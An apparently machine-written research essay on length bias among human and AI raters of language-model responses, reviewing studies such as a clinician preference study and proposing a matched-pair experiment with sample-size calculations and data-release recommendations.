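Fleckenstein and colleagues trust the professionals because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than highly trained raters. This argument is weak, since they themselves cite two earlier studies in which experienced raters' scores followed essay length slightly more closely than novices' did. Training may teach raters what length is a sign of, or it may reinforce a habit of using length as a shortcut. Their better argument is that a long essay can be a sign of fluency in a timed 30-minute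 test, while a long email may only ramble. An expert standard therefore has to state what the text is for.

Written guidelines are supposed to state what counts as a mistake, but people read the same rules differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a model answer, after half an hour of training. Two raters gave the same response the same score only 52.2% of the time, and they differed by more than two points in 17.1% of cases. Before calling a choice a breach of the guidelines, a publisher should check that several people who have read them agree.

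Guidelines can also change the judgment they are meant to check. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters who looked for specific errors with raters who gave only an overall score. The first group's overall scores followed the errors more closely. Measuring ordinary users' choices against such scores would confuse choosing a response with checking it for errors.

A good rubric can reward the useful content in longer answers without rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI raters scored answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually met more of the criteria and scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But generators that were wordy throughout gained nothing from it. Three sets of answers averaging about 520 characters had a mean score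 of 0.868, almost the same as the 0.875 for three sets averaging about 230.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored outputs against rubrics, which took a median of 4.73 minutes, compared with 1.92 for a direct comparison. The better output got the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, whereas direct comparisons favored it 66.9% of the time. But the better output was nearly always the longer one, so direct comparison may have done better partly because the lawyers gave credit for length, which the rubrics didn't reward.

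### Where length taste ends

When the data should reflect what people want, the rater's own later judgment is the right standard for whether a choice was a mistake. If a rater picks the longer of two answers about a kettle, learns that two of its sentences are padding, and picks it again because they like its friendly tone, the choice reflects a taste for length. A rater who picked it because it looked thorough, and who switches after learning about the padding, made a mistake.

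Choosing the longer response is a mistake when that response fails the purpose of the data, or when the rater would reverse the choice after seeing what the extra words contain. If the purpose is to teach facts, a false answer is the wrong choice however much the rater likes long answers. When both responses are good enough for the purpose, the choice can be a matter of taste. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, so at least part of the link between length and ratings there looks like taste.

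Even a rater's considered preference can mislead a developer if the raters differ from the users. A rater at a desk may sincerely like a six-paragraph response that someone on a phone would hate. The rater has made no error, but the developer would be wrong to treat the label as the phone user's preference.

A longer time limit is not enough to find out what a rater would think on reflection. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between people's accuracy and the time they spent was 0.099, and among those who worked from an explanation it was −0.539. These people chose their own pace and may have spent longest on the claims they found hardest, so the figures do not rule out a benefit from extra time. A fair test would assign the time at random. It would also need a group that simply judges the same pairs again, because people reverse many choices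 without learning anything new, as the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

### Longer winners in a clinical study

*Preferred, Not Safer* (August 2026) shows that it is hard to attribute raters' choices to length, even with expert raters and safety scores. On an online platform, at least 732 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers to medical questions, without knowing which of 13 language models had written each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure.

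The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and a model's popularity was a poor predictor of its safety. Clinicians gave the most preferred model a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred and 6.8% for the second least preferred. However, the models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates partly depend on which ones each model received.

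Comparing the two answers within a pair avoids that problem. For 5,168 comparisons, the study includes a clinician's choice and that clinician's scores for both answers.

| Chosen answer's score against the rejected one's | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| Equal | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer that they scored as less accurate or more harmful. The title describes the large middle row better than the bottom one. When two answers are equally safe, a clinician may reasonably choose the longer one because it explains the treatment more fully. By the safety standard, only the choices in the bottom row, about 108 pairs for accuracy and 206 for harmlessness, could be mistakes, and the study doesn't report how many of those choices were the longer answer.

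The study estimates how well different features predict the choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together score 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together score 0.588, and all the features combined score 0.731. The study calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and concludes that they slightly outweigh safety. But completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can do harm. Because the study pools the three features, length could account for most of the 0.588 or almost none of it.

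Clinicians gave 49.6% of the long answers a failing score for accuracy, compared with 24.1% of the short ones. But the long and short answers responded to different questions, and harder cases may draw longer answers. The gap is therefore weak evidence that a longer answer to the same question is less accurate. Failures were also more common on long case descriptions than on short ones.

The scores could also hide a length bias, as HelpSteer's could, because the same clinician chose between the answers and scored them. A second clinician who did not know the choice could score the answers independently. The study would then need to count mistakes separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, estimate the effect of length separately from that of completeness, and change the length of some answers. The study presents its analyses as probes of possible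 mechanisms and does not claim to have identified causes.

### A direct test

A direct test compares a_L with a_S on purpose-built pairs, using questions with checkable answers. Suppose a recipe for four people uses 300 g of rice, and the user wants to cook for six. The right amount is 450 g, and a typical wrong answer is 400 g. The experimenter writes a short and a long version of each answer, with the long version adding only remarks irrelevant to the amount. The experimenter then pairs the long right answer with the short wrong one, and the short right answer with the long wrong one.

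The same mistake appears in both pairs, but it may be harder to see among more words. A separate group of people is therefore told to look for the error in each answer on its own. The experimenter keeps the questions on which this group finds it equally well in the short and long versions. The discarded questions show how often people with no bias towards length miss errors because an answer is long.

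New raters then choose between the responses, which are shown in random order. Each rater sees only one of the two pairs for any question, and the longer response is the better one in half of the pairs they see. The split is even because an uneven one can make raters look more accurate than they are. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that AI raters comparing answers about images looked fairly accurate, at over 65%, when the less informative answer was the better one in 32% of pairs. When it was the better one in half of the pairs, their accuracy fell to about 55%. The effect of informativeness shrank when the answers were made equally long, but most of it remained, which is a reason to lengthen answers with words that carry no information.

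An experimenter could save some work by using existing pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for AI raters that human raters could also take, has 350 pairs in which one model wrote both a correct and an incorrect response, with average lengths of 562 and 561 tokens. Because the averages are nearly equal, a rater can't score well just by picking the longer response. The rater could still be biased towards length, so the experimenter would have to sort the pairs by whether the correct or the incorrect response is longer.

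Suppose the raters are right in 85% of the pairs with a longer better response and in 75% of the others. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a_L(1 − a_L) + a_S(1 − a_S)] / (a_L − a_S)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.85 and 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 247, and smaller gaps require far larger samples.

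| a_L | a_S | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 85% | 75% | 247 |
| 82.5% | 77.5% | about 1,000 |

A gap of 10 points is a sensible target. It is slightly smaller than the 11.4 points worked out earlier for WebGPT's human labels.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, so a study needs more judgments when raters each make several. In the lawyers' length inversion, 12 lawyers made 300 judgments, and the interval for the drop in win rate ran from 11.3 to 41.1 points. With 300 independent judgments, it would have run from about 19 to 34, half as wide. By this rough estimate, the lawyers' judgments carried about as much information as 80 independent ones.

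Statisticians often allow for the similarity between one rater's judgments by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater in each group and ρ measures how alike those judgments are. If ρ is 0.1, the test needs about 840 judgments per group when each rater contributes 25, but only about 350 when each contributes 5. It is therefore better to spread the same number of judgments across more raters. Giving every rater both kinds of pair also helps, because differences in general skill then cancel out. Reusing a few questions increases the number of judgments needed in the same way as reusing a few raters.

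If a_L turned out higher than a_S, the raters would have a length bias when measured against the correct answers, but the bias might not harm a real dataset. Suppose the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Raters with a_L = 85% and a_S = 75% would be right in 595 + 225 = 820 pairs, while raters with 80% accuracy on both kinds of pair would be right in 800, so leaning towards length helps. If the longer response were better in only 300 pairs, the bias would do harm, because the biased raters would be right in 780 pairs, 20 fewer than the unbiased raters.

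One topical search of arXiv, a preprint server, found no study that compares human raters' accuracy when the better response is longer with their accuracy when it is shorter, using pairs of matched difficulty with a known better response. The search may have missed papers, especially recent ones. The closest substitutes are the ratings from Wu and Aji and the lawyers' length inversion, but neither matches the pairs on difficulty.

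### What publishers would have to release

Outsiders could do much of this work on existing datasets if publishers released more than the text and the label. PRISM identifies the rater and generator behind each rating and includes the ratings of all the answers and people's reasons for choosing, but it has no independent measure of quality. *JudgmentBench* has quality levels that its researchers set in advance, though the only evidence for those levels is the instructions given to the generator and some limited checks.

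Some publishers can't release individual records. *Preferred, Not Safer* recommends sharing only aggregate statistics and selected examples from its clinical platform. Its publishers could still report separate counts of mistakes for pairs in which the better answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter.

| What to release | What it allows others to check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
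| Generator of each response | Whether a strong model wins as often when its response is shorter, and whether the longer response wins when one model wrote both | How the pairs were built |
| Sampling rule, including discarded pairs and replaced responses | Whether the chosen-longer rate was as high before the publisher filtered or edited the pairs | How the pairs were built |
| Rater type and instructions | Whether people made the choices, and whether the rules asked for fuller answers | Rater length bias, which needs human raters and a stated task |
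| Ties | How far dropping ties raised the chosen-longer rate, and whether raters lean towards length when an independent judge sees no difference | How the pairs were built, and rater length bias |
| Repeat ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater | Whether a lean towards length is steady or random, and how many independent judgments the data are worth | Rater length bias, as opposed to noise |
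| Independent quality label for a random sample of pairs, with the size of the difference | How often the longer response is better, and raters' accuracy when it is and when it isn't | Longer responses being better, and rater length bias |
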